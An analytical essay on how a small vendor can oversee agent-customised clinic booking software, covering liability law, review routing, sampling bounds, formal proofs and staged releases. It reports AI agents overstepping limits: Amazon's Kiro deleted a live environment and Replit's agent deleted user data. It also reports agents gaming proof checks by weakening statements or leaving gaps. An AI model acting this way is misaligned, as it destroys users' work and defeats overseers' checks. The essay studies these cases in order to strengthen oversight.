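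Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must assess security risks, document the components in their products, test regularly and deal with vulnerabilities. Orrick notes that repeating the same tests isn't enough, because new threats may require new tests. Manufacturers must support a product for at least five years, unless people will use it for less time.

Each clinic's copy would change 2,600 times in five years. The Act lets a manufacturer supply security updates for only its latest version, provided that users of older versions can move to it at no extra cost. This suits a vendor with one product, but the Dublin clinic can't simply move to York's version, which lacks Dublin's carers' page and has York's refund rule. The vendor would probably have to support every copy separately.

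The Act's special terms for tailor-made products, those fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business user, offer the vendor little relief. Sorena, drawing on the Commission's answers to common questions, explains that the two sides can agree to depart only from the requirements for secure default settings and free security updates. The Dublin clinic could agree to pay for security updates, but not to go without them. A standard booking program with a few altered rules would also probably not count as tailor-made.

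Manufacturers don't yet know in detail what will satisfy the Act. The guidance isn't binding, and as of the end of July the EU hadn't approved any of the technical standards that would give manufacturers who follow them a presumption of compliance. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* reports a proposed two-month delay for standards due in 2026. The Act's own dates haven't changed.

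### When does a changed copy become a new product?

The vendor may have 500 products from the start, because the Commission's guidance treats variants of a program as distinct products if they differ in their components, configuration or available functions. A manufacturer can still reuse its risk assessment and documents across a family of similar products, as long as the differences don't affect security. A vendor whose copies all had the same access-control code could reuse much more than one that let agents rewrite that code for each clinic.

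A copy can also become a new product later if it undergoes what both laws call a substantial modification. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a software update is substantial if it changes the product's intended purpose in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, or if it increases the security risk. Adding a language or making a cosmetic change usually isn't substantial, but adding a place for users to enter data may be, because it gives attackers another way in.

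The liability directive uses the threshold in product safety rules such as these where they set one. Otherwise it applies its own test, which is harder to meet. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in an unforeseen way and also create or increase a hazard. The same update might therefore create a new product if the program is installed, but not if it runs only on the vendor's servers.

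The table applies these rules to the Dublin copy. The last column is about the liability directive.

| Change | New product? | Who counts as the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor adds a menu in Irish | Usually not | The vendor |
| The vendor repairs the carers' check | No, if the repair only reduces risk | The vendor |
| The vendor adds the carers' page | Probably | The vendor |
| The clinic's agent adds the page, using tools the vendor sells for this | Probably | Probably still the vendor |
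| The clinic leaves the vendor, keeps the code and adds the page | Probably | The clinic |

The last two rows differ because the person who modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if the change was outside the original manufacturer's control. A vendor has control if it authorises or consents to the change. Willems expects vendors to sell customers tools for changing their products, and a vendor that did so might therefore remain liable for changes made by its customers' agents. A clinic that left could still avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part it hadn't modified.

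The Cyber Resilience Act is narrower here. Its definition of a manufacturer, as Springlex reproduces it, covers those who market products under their own name, so a clinic that changed a program only for its own use probably wouldn't qualify.

If 2% of the vendor's 5,000 weekly changes were substantial, it would have to assess 100 new products a week. Its three reviewers would have 36 minutes for each one if they did nothing else. They wouldn't have to repeat tests of unaffected parts, but they would need to know which parts those were.

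The vendor could reduce the number of changes that create a new product by using its first risk assessment to limit agents to an outer layer, such as page layouts and reports. Changes within those limits would seldom create a new product unless they added some other risk. If the vendor simply listed "any change an agent might make" as foreseen, it would not have assessed any risks, and a court would be unlikely to accept the assessment.

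### What the clinic's contract covers

Who bears the clinic's own losses depends mostly on its contract. According to Stanford Law School's article, AI-built products come with virtually the same terms that software companies have used for decades. These terms offer the program "AS IS", disclaim warranties and limit the vendor's liability. Companies wrote them for code that engineers had written and reviewed, but now also use them for code that nobody has examined.

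The article doesn't analyse particular contracts, but its claim is plausible, since a general disclaimer doesn't depend on how the vendor makes its software. However, the European Union's directive forbids manufacturers to exclude or limit by contract their liability to an injured person. The Dublin patient could therefore claim against the vendor regardless of what the clinic had signed, but the clinic might be unable to recover a week's lost income.

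American law gives the vendor more freedom to limit its liability. Businesses can generally sell software "as is" and cap the damages they owe each other, although courts may refuse to enforce such terms in cases of fraud, gross negligence or extreme unfairness. A vendor that advertised expert review while nobody read the code would be in a weak position. An injured patient hasn't signed the contract, so it wouldn't normally bind her, but her claim could be harder to win than in Europe. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under no-fault liability rules. If it doesn't, she would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the vendor's failure to take reasonable care caused her injury.

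Reasonable care doesn't necessarily mean reading the code. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the carers' page has a 1% chance of causing $200,000 of harm, an expected loss of $2,000. If a test with two carers and two patients costs $10, skipping it looks negligent. If the vendor needs 125 full-time readers at $100,000 a year each to read every change, that comes to $25,000 per clinic each year. If reading would prevent a 5% yearly chance of the same harm, it would save each clinic only $10,000 a year, so skipping it wouldn't be negligent under the formula. Courts seldom do this calculation so explicitly, but a vendor that skipped a cheap, well-known test would probably have more trouble defending itself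 than one that tested thoroughly and left the code unread.

The Stanford article is more convincing about disclosure. If the clinic asked how the vendor made the software, a truthful answer would be that agents wrote it, other agents tested it against simulated services, and the scores were high enough. A clinic manager has no way to judge that answer, and the article points out that there is no industry standard for what score is sufficient or how to audit such software.

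As a remedy, it suggests warranties based on satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios or the accuracy of the simulated services. It says nobody offers these yet, partly because insurers have no category for unreviewed software and investors would see the new terms as extra liability. A warranty based on an overall score would also suit this failure poorly, because a program could satisfy 98% of simulated users and still let any carer cancel a stranger's scan. A promise about specific behaviour would be more useful to the clinic, for example that no carer can open the record of a patient who isn't in their care. Sion and April's verification contract already lists such guarantees, and a sales contract could attach a repair deadline and compensation to each.

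### Can the approver go to prison?

Seemann considers the question from the position of the person who approves a release. Even if agents did all the work and made fewer mistakes than any human team, they would still make some. Most would be trivial, such as a message that arrives twice, but others could destroy a spacecraft or give a patient a fatal dose of radiation. When people wrote the code, a company could point to the programmer responsible. Seemann doesn't think this was always fair, but expects organisations and courts to keep looking for a person to hold responsible.

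Seemann imagines a trial in which a developer blames the language model for a bug. The judge replies that the developer signed off on the release, and that a court can't send a model to prison but can sentence a person. Seemann's real example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which individual developers took some of the blame.

That example shows that employees can face punishment for software, but it involved deliberate cheating, while the Dublin failure was an honest mistake. In most cases of honest mistake, the injured person claims money from the company, and a criminal conviction would normally require something worse, such as recklessness or gross negligence. The employee's risk depends partly on what they signed. Someone who signs "I have reviewed this change" without opening it has made a false statement, which is harder to defend than a missed bug. The same employee could truthfully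 sign "The carers' access test ran and passed" in a minute.

Seemann expects people to gamble that unread code will work, and compares them to Tesla drivers. In June 2026, Denmark approved Tesla's self-driving system on the condition that the driver pays attention and remains responsible. The comparison is useful, but software adapted for each customer is harder to oversee because there are many versions to watch instead of one road.

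### What Amazon changed after its outages

Some companies have reportedly responded to failures by requiring more approvals. The best-known reports concern Amazon, and they are partly in dispute.

In December 2025, a system used by customers of Amazon's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also confirmed that it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

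Further outages hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times obtained a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

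Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. It said that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and that someone had removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Managers may have planned the senior sign-off rule and then dropped it. Only the peer review for production access is confirmed.

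Senior approval of code might not have prevented either incident Amazon describes. In December, narrower permissions could have stopped the agent without anyone reading the code. In March, the bad advice came from a page that somebody should have updated or deleted.

Last Week in AWS objects that mandatory peer review depends on experienced staff, whom Amazon has been laying off by the thousands. It criticizes Amazon for removing the people who prevent failures and then blaming those left without their help.

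### Forty-three seconds per change

The same objection would apply even more strongly to the clinic vendor. If a named person had to approve each of its 5,000 weekly changes, the three reviewers could spend only 43 seconds on each. Every reviewer would sign about 1,667 changes a week and take the blame for any that failed, with almost no chance of finding the fault beforehand.

Those signatures wouldn't protect the patient or shield the vendor from her claim, because the vendor's liability under the directive doesn't depend on whether anyone approved the code. They might hurt the vendor in a negligence case, because its records would show that an employee had approved 150 lines of access-control code in less than a minute, and that managers had arranged the work so that this was normal.

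Having a named person approve a change is still useful when that person has enough time to check it, enough knowledge to understand what could go wrong, and permission to stop the release even if a customer is waiting. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a carer may see a patient's notes, and people tend to think harder about a decision when their name is on it.

The vendor could measure whether its approvers have this kind of control. Each month, it could slip 20 changes with known faults into the review queue, with a safeguard that keeps them from ever reaching a clinic. This applies mutation testing to the approval process. If reviewers stop 15 of the 20, their approval is a real check, but if they stop only one, it is a formality. The vendor would then have learned this before an accident, and punishing the reviewers wouldn't fix it.

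In the Dublin case, the employee who clicked "approve" made the last human decision, but a manager had already made more important ones. The manager had decided that a change to patient-record access could go out after a 43-second review, and had set staffing and the volume of changes at levels that made longer reviews impossible. That manager could have required a test with two carers, closed this part of the code to agents, or taken on fewer clinics that needed customised software. If the vendor wants a named person to answer for the failure, it should name someone who had those choices.

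## Which forms of oversight can a small team sustain across many copies?

The manager responsible for the Dublin clinic's copy has three reviewers, who together can do 60 hours of careful reading a week. The checks discussed so far would take 88 hours, not including time to read the code. Comparing changed test results with clinics' requests takes 21 hours, updating scenarios takes 42, and settling disputes between builders and verifiers takes 25.

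A small team therefore has to choose oversight measures by how the staff time they require grows. The time to read all the code grows with the number of lines, and the time to approve every change grows with the number of changes, so both rise whenever agents work faster. Other measures take more time only when the vendor gains customers or customers have new requirements, and the time required for a few hardly grows.

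### Keeping customers' code away from patient records

The vendor could divide each clinic's program into a shared core and an outer layer. The core would handle logins, permissions, payments, patient records and deletion. Agents could write whatever a clinic wanted in the outer layer, such as pages, reports and waiting-list rules, but that code would have no password for the database. To show an appointment, the code would have to request it from the core on behalf of a particular user, and the core would check whether that user may see the appointment.

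With this design, Dublin's request would have needed a small change to the core to record who cares for whom, and people would have read that change closely. The agent could then have made the same mistake on the carers' page without exposing anyone, because the core would have blocked access to the neighbour's appointment. The same check would protect every page that agents write later, including those whose code nobody reads. The vendor would also have to stop the outer code from sending data to other websites or reaching another clinic's records.

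Replit, whose tools let people build applications with AI, adopted such limits after an accident. In 2025, its agent deleted data from a user's application because Replit hadn't properly separated development data from live data (Hall, 2026, *AI code quality*). The data was recovered. Replit then separated the two by default and kept the agent away from live data during development, which removed the danger without anyone having to read more code.

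A written instruction is weaker protection than permissions, because an agent may overlook an instruction but can't edit a repository it has no access to. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) gives a sample prompt that tells an agent not to modify authentication (the code that checks who a user is), billing, existing test expectations, or migrations, which change the structure of stored data. The vendor could use the same list but should enforce it with permissions.

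The time people spend on the core depends much more on its size and how often it changes than on the number of clinics. Reading a core of 30,000 lines for the first time would take each reader 100 hours. After that, the danger is that the core keeps growing. If one in fifty of the clinics' 500 weekly requests required a change to the core, the team would have ten such changes to read each week, and each would make the core a little harder to understand.

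The outer layer can cause harm even with limited access. A new page layout could push a patient's allergy warning off the screen, and the refund code could still count weekends, without breaking any access rule. A mistake in the core is rarer but worse, because it affects all 500 clinics.

### Settings instead of code

Many differences between clinics don't need separate code. Leeds could have a refund period of two working days and York a period of one week, and the same code would read each clinic's value. Barua (2026), in *Configuration Over Customization*, recommends this for companies with more customers than they can assign engineers to. Barua thinks companies usually reach that point in the high tens of customers. Barua runs Ampersand, which sells a system of this kind, so the essay is partly an advertisement.

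Barua's example is a program that reads the expected closing date of a sale from customers' Salesforce accounts, where each customer may store it under a different name. One program can serve every customer by looking up the right name in a stored list. The list keeps a history of every change, rejects entries of the wrong type, records each use, and warns the vendor about changes to a customer's account that could matter.

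The clinic vendor could search all 500 refund settings for ones that no clinic had ever confirmed, which would be hard to do across separate copies. The search would find York's inherited rule immediately. But Barua also warns that a system with too many settings becomes impossible to understand, and that a customer's more complicated business rules don't fit neatly into a list. A waiting list that depends on each doctor's holidays and patients' travel times probably belongs in outer-layer code.

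### Who decides which changes are risky?

A person should still approve changes to authentication, payments, data deletion or permissions. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* requires more than one reviewer for code that keeps each customer's data separate. Most other changes could go ahead after automatic checks. This approach is called routing by risk, and the difficulty is recognising which changes are risky.

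The agent that wrote a change shouldn't classify it. If the agent in Dublin had detected that it was exposing patients' notes, it would presumably have written different code. Companies that route changes classify them with a separate model, fixed rules, or the record of similar changes.

Vercel, which makes tools for building websites, uses a separate model to label each pull request as high or low risk, according to its article *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A person must approve high-risk changes, which include those to authentication, payments, security, infrastructure and data integrity. An agent approves the low-risk ones. Two fixed rules override the model's label and require a person to approve any change that affects more than about 100 files or any file on a protected list.

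The model labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk. If 250 of the clinic vendor's 5,000 weekly changes were sensitive and the model missed 8% of them, 20 would go out each week without a person's approval. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this kind of error a potentially critical drawback of routing and suggests continuously monitoring the classifications.

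Vercel tuned its model to prefer false alarms, but it also tells the model to quote evidence of risk from the change and to choose "low" if it finds none. This rule could lead the model to underrate the risk of omissions. The fault on the Dublin carers' page, for example, was a missing check, so the model would have had no line to quote.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the fixed rules that Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, uses to decide how many AI reviewers a change gets. A vendor could use similar rules to decide when to call in people. A change gets the full set of reviewers if it is more than 100 lines long or affects a file whose path suggests it is related to security. Such rules are predictable, and an attacker can't use persuasion to change the result. But they are also crude, and assign the full set to 60% of reviews. If the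 clinic vendor's rules sent the same share of changes to people, its three reviewers would have 3,000 a week to approve.

Rules based on file paths work only if risky code stays in the paths they cover. In free forks it doesn't. For example, an agent in Hull reused the faulty appointment code on a new page. A protected core solves much of this problem because a change's repository then determines whether it can touch permissions, so nobody has to judge how dangerous the change looks.

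### Letting a type of change earn trust

Meta also uses past results to decide which changes can be merged automatically. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that treats changes differently according to their source. When a fixed program makes the edits, the program is approved once and its edits don't need separate approval. When an AI system writes the changes from one of Meta's standard sets of instructions, those instructions need a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reverts (changes undone after merging). Each change must also pass a risk check and an AI review. Meta limits how many changes each set of instructions can merge in a day, and waits before merging so that a person can object.

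At Meta, RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. These figures show that a large company can pick out hundreds of thousands of changes that seldom cause trouble, but not that RADAR reviews better than people do, because it took the safest changes and left the rest to human reviewers.

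Vercel has a fairer comparison, limited to low-risk changes. It reverted 2 of the 513 that people reviewed and none of the 671 that they didn't. Engineers could request a review of any change, so they may have chosen the ones that worried them. The numbers are also too small to rule out a modest difference.

Routing is supposed to give reviewers more time for dangerous changes, and at Vercel it partly did. The number of changes each reviewer handled fell from 13 a week to about five, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But the share that people approved with hardly any scrutiny stayed at about 12%. Only one change caused an incident during the experiment. The model had correctly labelled it as high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

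At the customer-messaging company Intercom, agents approve over 19% of changes with no human reviewer. The agents refuse large changes, so engineers have to split them up, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (the code that runs on its servers) and 5.39% of human-written ones. Agents are involved in more than 93% of its changes, so the few that people write themselves may be unusually difficult, which could explain much of the difference.

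Somebody also has to control the classifier. At the software company Ona, according to Stark, one team owns the classification tool, and the head of product design and engineering must approve any change to its criteria or prompt. Ona also treats switching to another AI model as a change of policy. The clinic vendor should apply the same rule to its trust records, because 60 good days with one model are little evidence of how the next one will perform.

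Routing takes more time as the number of risky changes grows. It misses any risky change that the classifier labels safe, and the vendor won't learn how often that happens unless someone reads some of the changes labelled safe.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose that a fraction p of all changes contain a serious defect. A randomly chosen change is free of defects with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all free of defects with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

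(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the reviewers read 300 changes and none has a serious defect, they can be 95% confident that the rate of serious defects is below about 3/300, or 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

This assumes that they notice every defect they read. If they notice each one with probability s, a sampled change reveals a defect with probability ps, and the bound becomes:

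p ≈ 3/(ns)

The vendor's agents produce 20,000 changes in four weeks. If reviewers read 300 of these, find no serious defects, and would spot half of any that were there, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious defects is 3/(300 × 0.5), or 2%, which is 400 of the 20,000 changes. If they found one serious defect, the bound would rise to about 4.74/(300 × 0.5), or 3.2%.

The formula doesn't include the total number of changes, so a vendor with 1,000 clinics would get the same 2% from reading 300 changes, though 2% would then mean 800 defective changes. Sampling is therefore one of the few kinds of reading that doesn't have to take more time as the vendor's output grows. Reading 300 changes of 150 lines each still takes 150 hours, or nearly 38 hours a week.

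The same formula is useful for judging companies' results. Intercom's initial pilot of just over 100 AI-approved changes had no reverts, which is compatible with a revert rate of up to 3%. Vercel calculates an upper bound of 0.6% for its 671 changes. If only half of serious defects led to a revert, the bound on defects would be about 0.9%. At the clinic vendor's volume, where 2,900 of 5,000 weekly changes (58%) go unreviewed, a 0.9% defect rate would mean 26 defective changes a week.

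### Faults that a sample misses

A clean sample does little to rule out rare disasters. If two of the 20,000 changes expose patients' records, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including at least one of them, and the reviewers might still miss it. To lower the bound from 2% to 0.1%, they would have to read 6,000 changes, which would take 3,000 hours.

Defects can also cluster. Suppose an agent has misunderstood one clinic's rules and gets all 40 of that clinic's changes wrong. The sample has only a 45% chance of including any of them, and about 270 of the 500 clinics would have no changes in the sample. The 2% bound on the total would still be correct, but it wouldn't protect patients at the clinic with the 40 defects.

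The reviewers could save time by reading 30 changes from each of ten clinics, since they would have to learn only ten programs. But if faults cluster by clinic, this is closer to a sample of ten than of 300. Even if the reviewers found nothing wrong at those ten, more than a quarter of all the clinics could still have serious problems.

Deliberately hidden faults are worse still, because they reduce s. If an attacker disguises a fault so well that reviewers notice it only 5% of the time, the bound for such faults is 20%, which is too loose to be of much use. The vendor should at least choose the sample after the agents have finished, so that neither an agent nor an attacker knows in advance which changes people will read.

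The test with planted faults, already suggested for approvers, would also estimate s. If the reviewers found 10 of 20, the best estimate would be 50%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. At 27%, the bound for the 300 clean changes would be 3.7% instead of 2%. The test also measures only how well reviewers find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

### What a formal proof guarantees

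Reading samples and running tests both leave cases unexamined. A formal proof covers every case of a precisely stated property, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. For the clinics' shared core, the property might be:

The program shows an appointment only to the patient, a registered carer of that patient, or a member of staff with permission.

A test might try two carers and two patients, while a proof would cover every possible combination, including ones no tester would think of. Nobody would have to read the code or the proof to know that the property holds, as long as the checker works and the mathematical model matches the running program.

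People still have to read the property. A program that never showed anyone an appointment would satisfy this one, so the vendor would need a second property saying that patients can see their own appointments. The first property also relies on the list of registered carers. If a receptionist registers the wrong person, the program will show that person the patient's appointments, and the proof will still be valid.

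This can go badly wrong, as an experiment with a much larger program shows. CompCert is a compiler whose makers proved that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used agents to move it from the proof system Rocq to another, Lean. The translated program built without errors, but when other agents first checked the translated statements, they found that 1,091 had become simply "True". "True" can always be proved, so the proofs of those statements would have passed the checker but guaranteed nothing.

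Agents can also cheat. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) warns that an agent allowed to edit the proof files may weaken the statement to be proved, leave a gap, or assume what it was supposed to prove. Its system therefore freezes the statement before the agent starts and rejects any proof with gaps or unapproved assumptions. Freezing doesn't help if the statement was already wrong. People reviewed every specification in *Vero* (2026), a test of whether agents can build whole verified programs, because its automatic checks couldn't establish that a specification was right or complete.

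### How much proofs cost in 2026

Proofs now require much less human work. The agents that moved CompCert, directed by one expert, completed all 4,908 required proofs in about six weeks, whereas the first version had taken about three person-years. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents contained technical direction. The agents used 83.5 billion tokens, mostly to reread the same material.

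But these agents were translating a complete set of definitions and proofs. About 59% of the tokens went to checking and repairing the definitions and statements, and only about 27% to the proofs. The reviewing agents could compare every statement with the original. The vendor can't make a similar comparison, because no document records exactly what the clinics want.

Proofs for small problems are quick and cheap. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a public benchmark at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The researchers don't yet know how much of this carries over to their customers' code, for which somebody has to write the specifications from scratch. Whole programs are also harder. *Vero* found that agents had more trouble organising a large collection of interdependent code and proofs than with individual proofs.

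Proved code seems to be very reliable within the limits of the proof. Ten agents built and proved lean-zip, a program for compressing files. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude tested lean-zip with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code. Claude did find two bugs outside the proofs, one in the unverified part of lean-zip that reads archive files and one in the software that runs every Lean program. A fix for the second came out on 14 April (Lean, 2026). Lean's proof checker can also be faulty. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that Lean accepted false proofs in July because of an error that its developers fixed within days.

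The work people must do for a proof depends mainly on how many properties they have to write and understand. Proof therefore suits a few rules in the shared core, such as who may see a record, because one proof would cover 500 clinics. It suits refund rules much less, because they differ between clinics and change often. If someone misread a rule when writing the property, the proof would only show that the software follows the misreading.

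### Releasing changes to a few clinics first

No check before release catches everything, so the vendor should also limit how many patients a bad change can reach. In a staged release, a new version of the core would go to five clinics, then 50, then the rest. At each stage, an automatic system would compare errors, cancellations and refunds with normal levels, and restore the old version if something looked wrong.

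After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone that, by default, releases configuration changes gradually, watches the network's health and automatically reverses the changes if it worsens. Cloudflare could do this before, but each team had to set it up separately, so use was inconsistent. The lesson for a small team is to build the mechanism once and make every copy use it.

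The early stages have to last long enough for problems to appear. Suppose a fault affects one booking in 1,000, and each of the first five clinics takes 100 bookings a day. The chance that the fault occurs at least once is 39% on the first day and 92% over five days. Waiting that long would delay urgent security fixes, so the vendor would need a faster route for those that still requires a person's approval.

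Staged release works much less well for customer copies, because a change to Leeds's waiting list affects only one clinic. The vendor could run the new version beside the old one for a few days, giving both the same requests but acting only on the old version's answers. It would then send the clinic a list of differences, such as three patients who would have received a refund under one version but not the other. The clinic's manager could spot a misread rule from this list. This would take the vendor little work, but it would add to the clinics' work, and it can't test a page that patients haven't yet seen.

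Monitoring also catches problems that code review can't. Most of Intercom's largest outages came from infrastructure, customers' unexpected behaviour or other companies' failures, not from changes to its product's code. Intercom expects the engineer who releases a change to watch it go live and be ready to reverse it. The clinic vendor couldn't copy that rule, since watching 5,000 changes a week for ten minutes each would take over 800 hours. Its staff would have to respond to alarms instead, and they would miss any fault that doesn't set one off, such as one that lets a carer read a neighbour's notes.

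Changes meant to make releases safer can themselves cause failures. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February to one such change, which automated a risky manual process. The vendor should treat its release system as part of the core, because a fault in it could reach every clinic.

### Harm that rollback can't undo

Rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo the effects of the change. If a neighbour has read a doctor's notes or a patient has missed a scan, restoring the code can't reverse that. In Hall's example, an agent makes a program retry failed payments without a way to recognise duplicates. Reversing the change stops further double charges, but the vendor still has to find and refund the patients who have already paid twice.

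Rollback may also fail if the new version has changed how the program stores its data, because the old version may not be able to read it. Cate describes this problem in the launch of Twill's new platform, which organised its data so differently from the old one that the two couldn't run side by side and the team couldn't go back. The two-person team delayed the launch by about a month and used the time to clean up the data, practise moving it and strengthen the new system. The worst fault in the first week was a display that showed cents as dollars.

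The vendor can make some harmful actions easier to reverse and block or pause others. The core could keep deleted records for 30 days, refuse to charge the same card twice for one appointment, and pause a clinic's program if it tried to cancel more than a few appointments in a minute. These safeguards would work whether an agent, an attacker or a receptionist caused the problem. People would have to attend to them only when setting them up or responding to an alarm.

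In some emergencies, the vendor must switch off part of the program. If the carers' page is exposing records, for example, the vendor has to disable it in every copy within minutes, and the clinics have to carry on by telephone. Hall recommends a separate approval and a rehearsed recovery for any release that alters stored data. The vendor should rehearse shutdowns too, because an untested switch may not work in the 40 copies where an agent has moved the page. In a monthly exercise, it could switch off one feature at a few volunteer clinics, restore a backup, and time both.

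Before starting its experiment, Vercel set conditions for ending it, including a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the normal level. The vendor should also set such limits in advance, because they are hard to agree on while customers are waiting.

### A plan for 60 hours a week

The vendor can combine these measures. Suppose it has 15 changes to the core each week, in addition to the 5,000 to the clinics' outer layers. The clinics' choices about permissions, payments and deletion are settings in the core, which agents can't alter without a person's approval.

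| Human work | Amount a week | Hours | What makes the hours grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people read every core change | 15 changes, 30 minutes each per reader | 15 | Changes to the core |
| Approve settings for permissions, payments and deletion | 60 settings, 5 minutes each | 5 | Customers and their requirements |
| Settle unclear rules with clinics | 60 rules, 10 minutes each | 10 | Customers and their requirements |
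| Read a random sample of outer-layer changes | 20 changes, 30 minutes each | 10 | The precision the vendor wants |
| Read changes with planted faults | 5 changes, 30 minutes each | 2.5 | The precision the vendor wants |
| Approve new packages and agents' instruction files | 10 items, 15 minutes each | 2.5 | New packages and instructions |
| Investigate alarms and failed releases | 10 cases, 30 minutes each | 5 | Customers and releases |
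| Rehearse shutdown and recovery | One exercise a month | 2.5 | Kinds of emergency |
| Total | | 52.5 | |

This leaves 7.5 hours for urgent work. The amounts are guesses that a real vendor would have to replace with its own figures after a month or two.

The plan saves most of its time on the clinics' rules. Each clinic still has about one new rule a week, but an agent asks the clinic what should happen in a specific case, and the answer becomes a hidden scenario. These answers form a simple version of Sion and April's verification contract. A separate agent checks the tests against the answers, and the reviewers see only the 60 or so rules that are unclear or contradictory. The weakness is that an agent decides which rules are unclear, so the reviewers should compare each of the 20 sampled changes with the clinic's original request, as well as reading the code.

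Automated checks would handle the rest. Every change would go through tests, hidden scenarios and an AI reviewer that can comment but not edit. Cloudflare pays an average of $1.19 per AI review and reviews each change an average of 2.7 times. At those rates, AI review would cost the vendor about $16,000 a week. Attack tests would run on all 500 copies after each release, and provenance records would show which copies contained a faulty package or template.

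The team also needs a rule for when it falls behind. Without one, reviewers would soon go back to approving access-control code in 43 seconds. Osmani suggests that a system of agents should stop producing work when human review can't keep up. If 30 core changes arrive in a week and the team can review only 15, the other 15 must wait, even if an important customer asked for one of them.

About 20 of the plan's hours scale with the number of clinics, so at around 690 clinics it would use all 60 hours, even if the core changed no more often than before. The plan also depends on the vendor having separated the core from the start. If the 500 copies had already diverged, agents would have to move each clinic's login and permission code back into a common core. At six hours of human checking per clinic, that would take 3,000 hours, or almost a year of the team's reading time.

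### What nobody would check

The reviewers would read the code of 20 ordinary outer-layer changes a week and leave about 4,980 unread. After 13 weeks, they would have read 260 of 65,000. If they found no serious defects, and would have spotted half of any in the code they read, the upper bound on the rate of serious defects would be 2.3%, or about 1,500 changes. The design of the core should keep most of those changes from exposing or deleting records, but the defects could still include wrong refunds, duplicate reminders and the hidden allergy warning.

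Nobody would check whether a person could still understand each clinic's outer layer. The vendor could automatically measure the layer's complexity and replace the worst parts, but the vendor's staff would often be reading that code for the first time during an outage. Nobody would catch a rule that the clinic had confirmed by mistake unless a patient complained.

No company has published results from a plan like this across hundreds of customer copies. Vercel, Meta and Intercom each applied their methods to their own products, with far more engineers than the vendor has. The plan also depends on clinics accepting that they can change almost anything except how the program handles logins, permissions, payments and records. If too many insist on changing those too, the vendor would have to either charge enough to hire more reviewers or maintain fewer copies.
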